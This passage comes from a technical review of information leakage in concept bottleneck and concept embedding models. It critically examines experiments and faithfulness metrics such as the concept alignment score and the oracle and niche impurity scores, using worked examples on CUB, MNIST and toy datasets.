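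This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence from Dot. A label predictor given the true values of 22 CUB concepts can reach 83.6% accuracy, so a CEM that scores 76.8% with 28 concepts has not exceeded any known limit on what concept values alone can achieve. However, the CEM's accuracy hardly depends on how many concepts supervise it, which would be surprising if its predictions relied mainly on the concept values.

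### Single scores leak without joint training

The soft CBM reaches 98.4% on the Trigonometric task, which shows that leakage does not require vectors. The model's score for "a₁ is positive" can rise gradually with a₁, and a linear predictor that adds two such scores can approximate the sign of a₁ + a₂.

Mahinpei and colleagues studied this problem in scalar models a year before CEMs appeared. At the time, researchers suspected that it was caused by joint training, in which the label loss directly shapes the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with sequential training, in which the label loss does not affect the concept encoder.

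One experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit is even or odd, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The experiment left out every 4 and 5, so both concepts were absent from every image and their true values carried no information. Even and odd digits were equally common, so a label predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

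A score reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "present" and "absent", and this distance varies even among images on the same side. The scores for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the images' first principal component, the single direction along which the images vary most, and those for "is a 5" correlated at −0.67. Training did not reward the encoder for storing this component, which alone is enough to tell even digits from odd ones with 86% accuracy.

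Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with meaningless ones to rule out the possibility that the scores helped only because fours and fives look like other digits. They defined each new concept by drawing a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values and counting the concept as present in every image on one side. The task was again to tell even digits from odd, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7, and training was again sequential. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

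| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 random concepts, the soft scores captured most of the task-relevant information in the pixels.

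The accuracy of the hard values also rises, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem in any form of representation. But if the annotation is the baseline, as in the definitions of Parisini and colleagues, this rise is not leakage, because the true value of a random concept carries some information about the digit even if the concept means nothing to a person. With that baseline, only the difference between the two columns counts as leakage.

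The amount of extra information that leaks into the embeddings also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another experiment, the team built a dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9% when the encoder's outputs were unbounded numbers and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to values between 0 and 1. In both cases, judging the concepts by the model's accuracy would overstate how well they predict the label.

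### Why extra units and decorrelation did not cure it

If the concepts leave something out, it seems natural to give the model a separate place to store it. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their toy data, the basis of TabularToy, where the label is 1 when at least two of three independent concepts are present. They annotated only two of the concepts. Accuracy from those two alone is again limited to 75%, because they determine the label when they agree, but the label depends on the third concept when they differ. (The paper gives the maximum as about 83%, which appears to be a mistake, since its own network reached 75% when trained on the true values of the two concepts.) A jointly trained CBM with just two units was more than 90% accurate.

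To find which units encoded the missing concept, the team measured how well each unit predicted it. They used the AUC, the chance that a unit gives a higher value to a random example with the concept than to a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the unit predicts the concept no better than chance. The three concepts are independent, so a unit that represents only one of them should have an AUC of 0.5 for the other two.

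| Model | AUC of the two annotated units for the third concept |
|---|---|
| Two concepts, two units | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| Two concepts, two units and one unannotated unit | 0.68 and 0.69 |
| All three concepts, three units | 0.64 and 0.66 |

The spare unit reduced leakage about the missing concept nearly to the level of the model with complete annotations, but that model also leaked. The joint training objective has no term that assigns the missing concept to the spare unit, and the label predictor can use the information wherever it is.

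The spare unit's AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs. Mahinpei and colleagues interpret this as the unit failing to align consistently with the concept. Some of the inconsistency may be a difference in sign between runs, because a unit with an AUC near 0 predicts the concept as well as one near 1 once its output is reversed.

These results also count against the hypothesis, reported in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), that leakage occurs because the bottleneck is too small compared with the input. A larger bottleneck did not stop the leakage here, and CEMs have far larger bottlenecks than soft CBMs.

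The survey lists entanglement between concepts as another possible cause, and concept whitening is designed to reduce it. The method rotates a network's internal representation so that each concept lies along its own dimension and no two dimensions are correlated. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of recognising digits below 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but none with "is a 3". They then chose a training run that passed the method's own purity checks and trained a small separate network on one dimension at a time. This network could predict any of the three concepts from any dimension, aligned or not, with over 95% accuracy.

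Two things had gone wrong. First, uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x² completely. Second, each dimension was a grid of values covering the image, but the purity checks used only one summary number per grid. That number could be pure while the grid held much more information. The 95% probably overstates what the whitened network could use, since its last layer received only an average of each grid. A CEM lacks even this safeguard, because its label predictor receives the full embedding and not just the score that summarises it.

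### Four causes in scalar models

Parisini and colleagues varied the suspected causes of leakage separately in soft and logit CBMs. They measured leakage with two scores based on mutual information, one for the label and one for other concepts. They counted one type of model as leakier than another only if at least one score was clearly higher and neither was clearly lower.

Weak concept supervision is the simplest cause. When the concept-loss weight λ is small, distorting the concept scores adds little to a model's total loss, and leakage is high. Raising λ reduced the leakage but never eliminated it, even when each concept was represented by a single number. Above a λ of about 10, training became less reliable. On TabularToy(0.25), for instance, only three of five runs reached 90% label accuracy, and in soft CBMs on 3dshapes the leakage rose again.

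The lowest leakage a model could reach depended on how expressive its concept encoding was, and it was higher for logit CBMs, whose concept values are unbounded, than for soft CBMs. Both types leaked about equally when λ was low, but raising λ reduced leakage less in logit CBMs. Because the annotated concepts were all binary, both encodings could carry more information than the labels required, and a CEM's 16 numbers per concept can carry much more.

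To test the effect of incomplete concept sets, the team trained soft CBMs on five datasets at three levels of λ, with and without some of the concepts. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The removed concepts mattered for predicting the label. On dSprites, the team dropped the two position concepts, which decide the label only when the shape is a heart. Hearts make up a third of the images, and a guess among their four labels is right a quarter of the time, so accuracy without the position concepts can be at most 2/3 + 1/12, or 75%. A label predictor trained on the remaining true concepts reached 74.9%. At low λ, the soft CBMs with incomplete sets were still about as accurate as those with every concept, because leakage made up the difference, but at high λ their accuracy fell.

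The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Parisini and colleagues gave soft CBMs a linear label predictor and made the label a more complicated function of the concepts on three artificial datasets. Leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision generally failed to prevent it. The results on one dataset, TabularToy, are hard to interpret because either the formula for the new label or a reported accuracy seems to be wrong. The formula makes the label 1 when c₃ is present together with c₁ or c₂. A linear predictor can compute this exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, but the paper reports 68.7% accuracy for a linear predictor on the true concepts.

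The original CEM also has a linear label predictor, and its result on the XOR task shows that this alone can force extra information into an embedding, even when the concept set is complete. Suppose each embedding depended only on its own concept. A linear predictor would then add a number A(c₁) from the first embedding to a number B(c₂) from the second, and predict a label of 1 when the sum is positive. To be right every time, it would need A(0) + B(1) and A(1) + B(0) to be positive, and A(0) + B(0) and A(1) + B(1) to be negative. But both pairs add up to A(0) + A(1) + B(0) + B(1), which cannot be both positive and negative. The predictor could therefore get at most three of the four equally common cases right, or 75%. The CEM scored 99.2%, so at least one of its two embeddings must have varied with something other than its own concept.

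## What does the concept alignment score show?

The concept alignment score (CAS) measures how well a concept's representation separates examples that have the concept from those that lack it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it together with CEMs to measure how faithful a representation is to its labels. Concept accuracy could not measure this because it evaluates only the concept score, while the label predictor uses a whole vector. CAS evaluates the vector, but it tests for something close to sufficiency and hardly tests for minimality.

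### How the score works

The calculation for N test examples has four steps.

1. Take one concept and collect its representation for every test example. In a CEM, this is the mixed vector.
2. Choose a number of clusters and group the examples with k-medoids. This algorithm picks some of the examples as centres and assigns every other example to the nearest one, trying to keep the total distance small. It does not use the concept labels.
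3. Compute the homogeneity of the clusters, h = 1 − H(C | clusters)/H(C), where C is the concept's true value. This is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that disappears once the cluster is known.
4. Repeat for every concept and for cluster counts of 2, 52, 102 and so on up to N, and average the results.

Suppose five of ten birds have white wings. One cluster contains four white-winged birds and one other, and the second contains one white-winged bird and four others. The concept has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.72 bits remain once we know a bird's cluster, so h is 0.28. It would be 1 if the clusters matched the concept exactly, and 0 if each cluster had the same mix as the whole set.

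Homogeneity has an advantage over accuracy when a concept is rare. If one bird in ten has white wings, a model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate, but a single cluster containing every bird has an h of 0. With few clusters, a high h is also good evidence of sufficiency, because the clusters come from the embedding and cannot contain more information about the concept than the embedding does.

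### The scores on five datasets

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported these averages over five training runs, as percentages:

| Dataset | Network without concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Trigonometric | 63.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 | 97.6 |
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
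| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

The CEM has the highest average on three datasets and is within about a point of the best on the other two. On Dot, its lead over the single-number models is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals are wide (85.2 to 99.6 for the hard CBM and 75.0 to 98.2 for the soft CBM). Its lead is clear on the two photograph datasets.

The columns measure slightly different things. For hard and soft CBMs, the team clustered the logits. A hard CBM's label predictor never receives the logits, so its CAS describes values that it doesn't use directly to make predictions.

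For a hybrid CBM, the team represented each concept by its own score together with all the unannotated units. On CUB, that makes 1,681 numbers, 1,680 of which are the same for every concept. The distances between birds therefore depend almost entirely on the shared units, and k-medoids must produce nearly the same clusters for all 112 concepts. The team attributes the hybrid's low scores to irrelevant information in the unannotated units. That is probably right, but this information lowers the scores only because it dominates the distances. A CEM can hold irrelevant information without scoring lower if the difference between "present" and "absent" is larger than the differences that information creates.

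### Separation without minimality

The Dot task shows that a model can have a high CAS even when its bottleneck holds a lot of extra information. The CEM's accuracy on this task proves that its bottleneck holds at least 0.62 bits about the label that the concepts don't provide, yet its CAS of 96.0 is the highest in the row. On the Trigonometric task, the soft CBM's accuracy is more than 20 points above the ceiling set by the true concepts, while the hard CBM's is close to that ceiling. The soft CBM's CAS is still 12 points higher than the hard CBM's.

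The earlier two-lamp example shows why. Suppose one model embeds "the left lamp is on" as (10c₁, c₂) and another embeds it as (c₁, 10c₂). Both vectors reveal the state of both lamps, so they contain the same information, including 1 excess bit about the right lamp.

The four possible vectors form a rectangle, and k-medoids with two clusters splits the examples along its longer side. For the first model, this separates left lamp on from left lamp off, so h is 1. For the second, it separates right lamp on from right lamp off, which gives no information about the left lamp, so h is 0. With two clusters, the score therefore depends on the scale of the numbers. A linear label predictor can undo the scaling by giving the small number a large weight, so the excess bit remains usable in both models.

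*V-CEM* proposes another geometric score, Concept Representation Cohesiveness, to check embeddings for information that does not belong to the concept. The score is the silhouette score of the embeddings when they are split into two groups by predicted concept value. It compares each embedding's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 indicates two tight, well-separated groups.

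Unlike CAS, this score falls when embeddings with the same concept value are spread out, so it comes closer to testing minimality. But it also depends on scale. If both lamp models predict c₁ correctly, the first scores 0.95 and the second about 0.10. Changing the first embedding to (100c₁, c₂) raises its score above 0.99 without removing any information about the right lamp.

### Small clusters raise every score

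Homogeneity is always perfect when every example has its own cluster, because no cluster can then contain two different concept values. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) pointed this out in *V-Measure*, the paper that defined homogeneity. Their measure combines homogeneity with completeness, which is high when examples of the same class share a cluster. CAS uses only homogeneity, and its average includes cluster counts close to the number of examples.

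This gives a substantial score even to a representation unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept is present in half the examples. If each cluster contains two examples, half the clusters are pure by chance, so h is about 0.5. With one example per cluster, h is 1. Averaged over all cluster counts from 2 to N, with clusters of roughly equal size, h is about 0.49. For a concept present in one example in ten, it is about 0.58, because more of the small clusters are pure by chance. The 57.3 for the network without concepts on Dot is therefore much closer to no alignment than it appears.

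The average also hides the contrast between the lamp models. The artificial datasets have 600 test examples, so the 12 cluster counts run from 2 to 552. With 52 or more clusters, k-medoids can separate all four combinations of lamps, and (c₁, 10c₂) has an h of 1. Its h is 0 with two clusters, but its average over the 12 counts is about 0.92.

Adding completeness would not solve the problem by itself. When k-medoids is set to 52 clusters, it has to produce 52, even if the differences within a group are only random noise, so completeness would also be low for a faithful embedding with noise. Reporting h separately for each cluster count would be more informative, because only the two-cluster result bears on a binary concept.

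### A high score with no concept training

On CUB, the network without concept training has a CAS of 82.1, slightly above the hard CBM's 81.2 and the soft CBM's 80.8. The confidence intervals overlap, so the network may not be better aligned than the two CBMs. But a measure of faithfulness to annotated concepts should give clearly higher scores to models that learned from the annotations, and CAS does not do so here.

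Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the reason is the link between concepts and species. Some CUB concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that learns to group birds by species also groups them in a way that fits the concepts. CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so clusters that each contain a single species are perfectly homogeneous for all 112 concepts. A model could use only a species code as the embedding for every concept and still achieve an h of 1, given enough clusters to separate the species. Each embedding would then hold about 7.6 bits, although a concept needs at most 1 bit.

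On CelebA, by contrast, the network without concepts has the lowest score. The team attributes the difference to concepts that are evenly balanced across the labels. This explanation seems incomplete, because every CelebA label is a combination of eight attributes and so determines all six concepts. A more likely reason is that the network predicts only 26.8% of CelebA labels correctly, compared with 73.4% on CUB, so its representation groups the faces by label much less cleanly. Balanced concepts also gain less from small clusters than rare ones do.

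### Species within the concept clusters

The same paper has more direct evidence about what else the embeddings contain. The team plotted the CUB embeddings of "has white wings" with t-SNE, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The birds with white wings formed one large cluster and the rest formed another, and both contained smaller clusters.

A t-SNE plot can distort distances, so the team also looked up nearest neighbours among the original vectors. For five random test birds, they displayed the five birds with the closest embeddings of "has white wings". The neighbours generally shared the bird's concept value and tended to be the same species. The team found similar patterns for three randomly chosen concepts, "has all purpose bill shape", "has brown upperparts" and "has solid breast pattern". They concluded that the embeddings form a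 hierarchy, separated first by concept and then by label.

A minimal embedding could not have this second level, because a white-winged bird's nearest neighbours would be a random selection of white-winged birds. If 20 equally common species had white wings, a neighbour would belong to the same species about one time in 20. The paper shows examples but does not report how often neighbours belong to the same species, so we cannot use this evidence to work out how many excess bits there are. We also cannot tell from it whether the embeddings store the species itself or visual features that birds of one species share, but both would violate minimality.

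*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, a later paper, extracts some of this inner structure by applying sparse autoencoders to the embeddings of a single concept. These networks rebuild each vector from a small number of active features, which people can then try to name. One autoencoder was trained on examples where the CEM predicted that the concept was present, and another on examples where it predicted that the concept was absent, so differences within either group go beyond the model's yes-or-no answer. In embeddings of "contains vegetables", a feature might correspond to onions or carrots.

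Twenty people checked features from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They agreed that 54.8% of the images assigned to a feature showed what its automatically generated name described, compared with 0.9% of randomly chosen images. The team also trained new models on the discovered labels. These models predicted matching concepts, which the original CEM had never been taught, with an average AUC of 0.85 on CUB and 0.93 on a task of adding handwritten digits. The AUCs measure the new models' predictions, so they do not show how clearly the original embeddings held the information. The evaluation also left out features that matched no known concept well.

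*Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the method one level further, for example from "apple" to "red apple", still using embeddings from a model trained only on the top-level concepts.

### Recovering concepts the model never learned

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested whether a CEM's bottleneck could predict concepts left out of its training. They trained CEMs and hybrid CBMs on 28 randomly chosen CUB concepts. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to predict each of the other 84 concepts from all 448 numbers in the bottleneck.

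The probes were 94.33% accurate on average for the CEMs and 91.83% for the hybrid CBMs. For the CEMs, accuracy was 95.47% on the 28 concepts they had learned, only about a point higher than on the 84 they had not. The team took this as a sign that CEM bottlenecks are more interpretable than hybrid ones and useful for other tasks. In the abstract, they describe the representations as "capturing meaningful semantics including and beyond their ground truth labels", but a minimal representation would capture nothing beyond the labels.

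However, the experiment lacks two comparisons that would show how much of the accuracy comes from extra information. One is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value, which can be high for rare concepts. The other is the accuracy of probes that receive only the true values of the 28 trained concepts. Even 22 true concepts are enough to identify most birds, and the species determines every remaining concept. A perfectly minimal bottleneck might therefore support good predictions of many untrained concepts, so only accuracy above that level would be evidence against minimality.

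*Probing the Probes* (2025) raises a separate problem for the claim about meaning. It found that probes often achieve high accuracy by relying on spurious correlations, so their accuracy is an unreliable measure of whether they have found the intended concept. On CUB, a probe for beak shape could succeed by recognising the species from its plumage. The bottleneck would then contain information that predicts beak shape without representing the beak. However, plumage information beyond the 28 trained concepts would still count as excess.

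### Information about the input during training

As their last piece of evidence, the team tracked mutual information during training. An information plane plots how much information a bottleneck carries about the input, I(X; Ĉ), against how much it carries about the label, I(Ĉ; Y), with one point for each stage of training. In CEMs and hybrid CBMs, the estimated information about the input kept rising. In hard and soft CBMs, and in the network without concepts, it tended to fall later in training. The team concluded that embeddings don't have to discard useful information about the input. They also argued that all this information flows through the concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole embedding. However, the concept loss acts on only one direction of each concept's pair of vectors.

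The curve can rise even if the bottleneck is minimal, because a model that learns its concepts better also gains information about the input. In the XOR data, for example, the two concepts together carry 2 bits, so I(X; Ĉ) for a minimal bottleneck could rise to 2 bits but no further. To test minimality, one would check whether I(X; Ĉ) exceeds the joint entropy of the concepts.

The estimates are not well suited to that test. The team added random noise to the bottleneck to keep the mutual information finite, so the estimates depend on how large the bottleneck's numbers are compared with the noise. In the earlier wing-length example, doubling the multiplier from three to six would raise the information from 1.66 to 2.60 bits, although the embedding before noise would distinguish the same lengths. Part of the rise in CEMs could therefore come from vectors that grow during training. A soft CBM's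 scores cannot grow this way because they must stay between 0 and 1.

The team also added more noise to larger bottlenecks, setting its variance to the number of dimensions divided by 100. For a soft CBM on CUB, the standard deviation is about 1.06, larger than the range of a concept score, so even a perfect score for a balanced concept would appear to carry only about 0.14 bits instead of 1. For a CEM, the standard deviation is about 4.2, and its effect depends on the size of the vectors. The curves show how the noisy estimates change within each model, but we cannot use them to measure how many excess bits a CEM holds or to compare it with a soft CBM.

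## Can other concepts be read off one concept's embedding?

We can find out what an embedding contains by training a probe, here a small network, to predict other concepts from it. To test whether the embedding of "has white wings" also describes the tail, we collect this embedding for many photographs and train a probe to predict "has white tail" from it. White-winged birds often have white tails, so we should expect some success even if the embedding is faithful. We therefore train a second probe to predict "has white tail" from only the true value of "has white wings". If the first probe does clearly better, the embedding contains information about the tail beyond what that true value provides.

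Because a probe can learn to rescale its input, its results should be less sensitive than the concept alignment score to whether the model stores a fact as a large or small number.

### The oracle impurity score

*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) turned this comparison into the oracle impurity score (OIS), which covers every pair of concepts. Calculating it for k concepts takes five steps.

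1. Split the test examples, using 80% to train the probes and 20% to evaluate them.
2. For every pair (i, j), train a probe with one hidden layer of 32 units to predict concept j from the learned representation of concept i.
3. Measure each probe's AUC for concept j, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The results form a k × k matrix, π(ĉ, c).
4. Repeat the process with the true value of concept i in place of its representation. This gives the "oracle" matrix, π(c, c).
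5. Compute OIS = (2/k)·‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The score is twice the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of AUCs. Since an AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, the score lies between 0 and 1.

In the two-lamp example, the embedding of c₁ is (c₁, c₂) and the embedding of c₂ is just c₂. Perfect probes would have these AUCs:

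| Input to the probe | AUC for c₁ | AUC for c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True value of c₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| True value of c₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Embedding of c₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Embedding of c₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The embeddings differ from the true values by 0.5 in one entry, so the norm is 0.5 and the OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. If both embeddings held both bits, two entries would differ by 0.5, and the OIS would be √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.

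Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the score also rises when an embedding contains too little information. If both lamp embeddings were pure noise, every AUC would be 0.5. The two probes for an embedding's own concept would each fall 0.5 short of an AUC of 1, and the OIS would again be 0.71. A high score is therefore evidence of leakage only if the model also predicts its concepts well.

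The oracle matrix matters most when the true concepts are correlated. For example, if half of all birds have white wings, half have white tails, and the two concepts agree in 80% of birds, then the true value of "white wings" predicts "white tail" with an AUC of 0.8. A faithful embedding of "white wings" also gives 0.8, so the difference is zero. Comparing the embedding with guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, would wrongly count 0.3 as impurity. If the embedding gave 0.95, only the extra 0.15 would count as impurity.

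For a categorical concept, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose computing one AUC for each value against all the others and averaging them, although their experiments used binary concepts. Suppose tails come in four equally common colours and an embedding reveals only whether the tail is red. The AUC is 1 for red. For each other colour it is 2/3, because the probe can rule out red tails but must guess among the rest. The average is 0.75, which reflects partial knowledge of the colour. For a continuous concept, one would have to divide the values into ranges or replace the AUC with another measure.

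### A concept spread over several representations

OIS examines one representation at a time, so it cannot detect information that appears only when several are combined. Suppose each picture shows three independent lamps and a random speck r that is black or white. The concepts c₁, c₂ and c₃ record whether each lamp is on. The embedding of c₂ is (c₂, r), and the embedding of c₃ is (c₃, r XOR c₁). Neither embedding alone predicts c₁, and the OIS is 0, but the two together determine c₁.

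The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same paper, looks for this kind of leakage.

1. For a target concept, measure how strongly each learned representation correlates with it, ignoring the sign. For a vector, use the single number with the strongest correlation.
2. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. The representations whose correlation exceeds β form the concept's "niche".
3. Hide the niche, and measure the AUC with which a small classifier predicts the concept from the remaining representations.
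4. Average the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

A score near 0.5 means the representations outside the niches do not predict the concepts. In the speck example, a perfect classifier would recover c₁ from the other two embeddings but do no better than chance on c₂ and c₃, so the NIS would be about (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67.

### Tests with known contents

To check the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built representations whose contents they knew. They used 3,000 examples with five mildly correlated binary concepts and represented each concept by a single number. In the pure version, this was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slots and used a different slot for each combination of the other four concepts' values, so each number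 determined all five concepts.

| Score | Pure numbers | Impure numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| NIS | 66.25% | 72.36% |

Both scores distinguished the two versions. Four standard measures from disentanglement research, which aims to store independent properties of the input in separate variables, differed between the versions by only about half a point at most.

But OIS greatly understated the impurity. If the hidden variables behind the concepts have a variance of 1, the true value of one concept predicts another with an AUC of 0.58. A perfect probe would reach an AUC of 1 from the impure numbers, so 20 of the 25 entries would differ by 0.42 and the OIS would be about 75%, more than three times the measured score. Each slot was about 0.003 wide, and a small network has difficulty learning a function that changes so often over such a short range. OIS therefore measures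 what a small probe can extract, which may be much less than the representation contains.

The other 2023 experiments used trained models. In one, the team gave each dSprites image a background colour that matched its label 75% of the time. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on these images still predicted the concepts well on the original images, but its label predictions became much worse, even though the concepts fully determine the label. Its OIS and NIS were both higher than those of a CBM trained without the colours. The team suspected that its concept scores encoded the background.

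Concept annotations also did not guarantee purity. Jointly trained soft CBMs had the lowest impurity of the methods compared, but concept whitening, which also learns from annotated concepts, had an OIS at least as high as that of methods without annotations. The comparison did not include concept embedding models (CEMs).

### High scores without leakage

Parisini and colleagues tested OIS on hard CBMs, which they regard as free of leakage because the label loss never affects the concept encoder and the label predictor receives only zeros and ones. The OIS was above zero on every dataset. It was about as high as the OIS of soft and logit CBMs that leaked substantially.

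The formula partly explains this. Probes trained on a finite sample have slightly inaccurate AUCs, and because OIS squares the differences, errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If the AUCs typically differ by 0.02 through chance, the OIS is 4%. The pure numbers in the 2023 test scored 4.69% although they contained no extra information. Ordinary prediction mistakes also raise the OIS. A hard CBM that mispredicts a balanced concept 3% of the time has an AUC of about 0.97 for that concept, compared with 1 for the oracle.

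OIS also varied widely when Parisini and colleagues evaluated the same model repeatedly, since each evaluation trains new probes. They then compared OIS with how much less accurate a model is, after all its concepts are corrected, than a label predictor trained on the true concept values. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between OIS and this accuracy gap ranged from −0.06 on HAM10K to 0.82 on 3dshapes, and it was statistically significant in only three. OIS still has some use as a measure of interconcept leakage, since the team's own interconcept score, which uses mutual information, had a lower correlation than OIS in three of the eight settings.

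Part of the mismatch arises because OIS does not use a probe to predict the label. In the Trigonometric task, the score for one number's sign can rise gradually with that number without revealing the sign of any other number. A model could therefore have an OIS of 0 and still exceed the accuracy limit set by the true concepts.

NIS has a more serious problem. Parisini and colleagues report that it was very high for hard CBMs and tended to fall as leakage rose. The birds with white wings and white tails show how this can happen. The two concepts agree in 80% of birds, which makes their correlation 0.6. If both representations are faithful, "white tail" belongs to the niche of "white wings" at thresholds below 0.6, so the classifier doesn't receive it and has an AUC of 0.5. At higher thresholds, the classifier receives it and predicts "white wings" with an AUC of 0.8. The NIS is therefore 0.6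 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. If each embedding instead stores both concepts in full, both embeddings correlate perfectly with both concepts. They then always fall inside the niche, and the classifier never receives them. The NIS drops to 0.5, the value for no impurity, although the leakage is as large as it can be. The OIS, by contrast, would rise from 0 to 0.28.

NIS can also be too high for vectors. Suppose a CEM spreads a concept over the 16 numbers in its embedding so that no single number correlates with the concept above 0.6. For every threshold above 0.6, the concept's own embedding counts as outside the concept's niche, and the classifier can use it to predict the concept perfectly. Even if the concepts are independent and nothing leaks, the NIS is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

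### Scores for concept embeddings

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, computed both scores on CUB. They did not include the original CEM but did include IntCEM, a variant trained to respond better to corrections. They also repeated the measurement after removing the half of the concepts that best predicted the species. These are some of their results before they applied their own compression method, in percent:

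| Model | OIS, all concepts | NIS, all concepts | OIS, half removed | NIS, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, trained independently | 3.77 | 65.15 | 14.27 | 74.16 |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 | 64.22 | 16.01 | 76.92 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 | 75.41 | 20.85 | 80.19 |

IntCEM has the highest scores, and its lead in OIS with all concepts is much larger than the reported uncertainty. ProbCBM also represents concepts as vectors, which are normally distributed, but its OIS is close to that of the hard CBM. Representing concepts as vectors therefore does not seem enough to explain IntCEM's result.

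The table may be unreliable. The hard CBM's OIS almost quadruples when concepts are removed, although missing concepts should not cause this model to leak. The rise presumably comes from the score itself or from how the team applied it. The paper's row for the jointly trained soft CBM, omitted here, looks like a copying mistake. Its OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31 exactly match the 2023 results for pure artificial numbers, including the margins of error.

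IntCEM's OIS of 8.74% is also surprising because it is so low. Since the species determines all 112 CUB concepts, a probe that could identify the species from one concept's embedding would predict every other concept with an AUC near 1. If the true concepts predicted one another with an average AUC of about 0.6, the OIS would then be around 80%. Yet in the original CEM, the nearest neighbours of an embedding tended to belong to the same species. Perhaps IntCEM's embeddings hold only part of the species information, or perhaps the probes extract little of it, as happened with the impure numbers.

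Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, measured the OIS of the original CEM's embeddings and found it worse than that of the true concept labels on most of their datasets. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the labels are the oracle and almost any learned representation would score worse.

Parisini and colleagues checked this more directly by reducing the CEM embeddings of one concept to two dimensions and colouring the points by the values of two other concepts. The points formed clusters that matched these values, most clearly on TabularToy(0.25), where the three concepts are only mildly related. So other concepts can be read off a CEM embedding, at least on this dataset, but neither OIS nor NIS reliably estimates how much.

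### Relationships between embeddings

The main experiments by Raman and colleagues examined whether related concepts have similar embeddings, which is a different property. For each concept, they averaged the CEM embeddings of all training examples in which it was present, then found which concepts had the closest averages. For comparison, they also represented each concept by its list of true values across the training examples, so concepts that often occur together were close.

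In the coloured version of MNIST, each digit always has the same colour, so "is a 2" and the concept for its colour are present in exactly the same images. The nearest CEM average was that of the matching digit or colour for 87% of concepts, compared with 100% for the lists of true values. The CEM result varied widely between runs.

On CUB, the team compared each concept's three nearest neighbours between CEMs trained from different random starting points. The overlap was 0.03, compared with 1.00 when neighbours were found from the lists of true values. With 112 concepts, two random sets of three neighbours would overlap by 3/111, or about 0.03, so a concept's neighbours in one CEM are practically useless for predicting its neighbours in another. The team's "faithfulness" measure, which compares a concept's neighbours with the concepts that have similar effects on species predictions, was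 0.06 for the CEM and 0.73 for the true values.

These results do not show that any embedding is unfaithful to its own concept. A CEM computes each concept's vectors with separate layers, and its label predictor has separate weights for each concept, so the training loss has no term that favours similar vectors for related concepts. Two embeddings could each take exactly two positions, as strict faithfulness requires, and still lie far apart even if their concepts always occur together. An embedding can also contain another concept's value without lying near that concept's embedding.

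The results matter to anyone who wants to use the distances. Raman and colleagues filled in uncorrected concepts from the nearest concepts a person had already corrected. On CUB, this improved label accuracy when they measured distance with the true values but reduced it when they used the CEM averages.

### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

Probes also miss the error in the earlier example of black wings and black beaks. An encoder that recognised black wings only by the beak could have an OIS of zero. Detecting this failure requires changing the image.

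Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used three tests in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* to check whether these models respect locality. A model respects locality if it predicts a concept only from the part of the input that determines it, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour".

- In the adversarial test, an algorithm searches for the change outside the relevant region that alters the concept score most.
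- In the substitution test, the team replaces the input with another example from the dataset that has the same value for the concept, again choosing the one that alters the score most.
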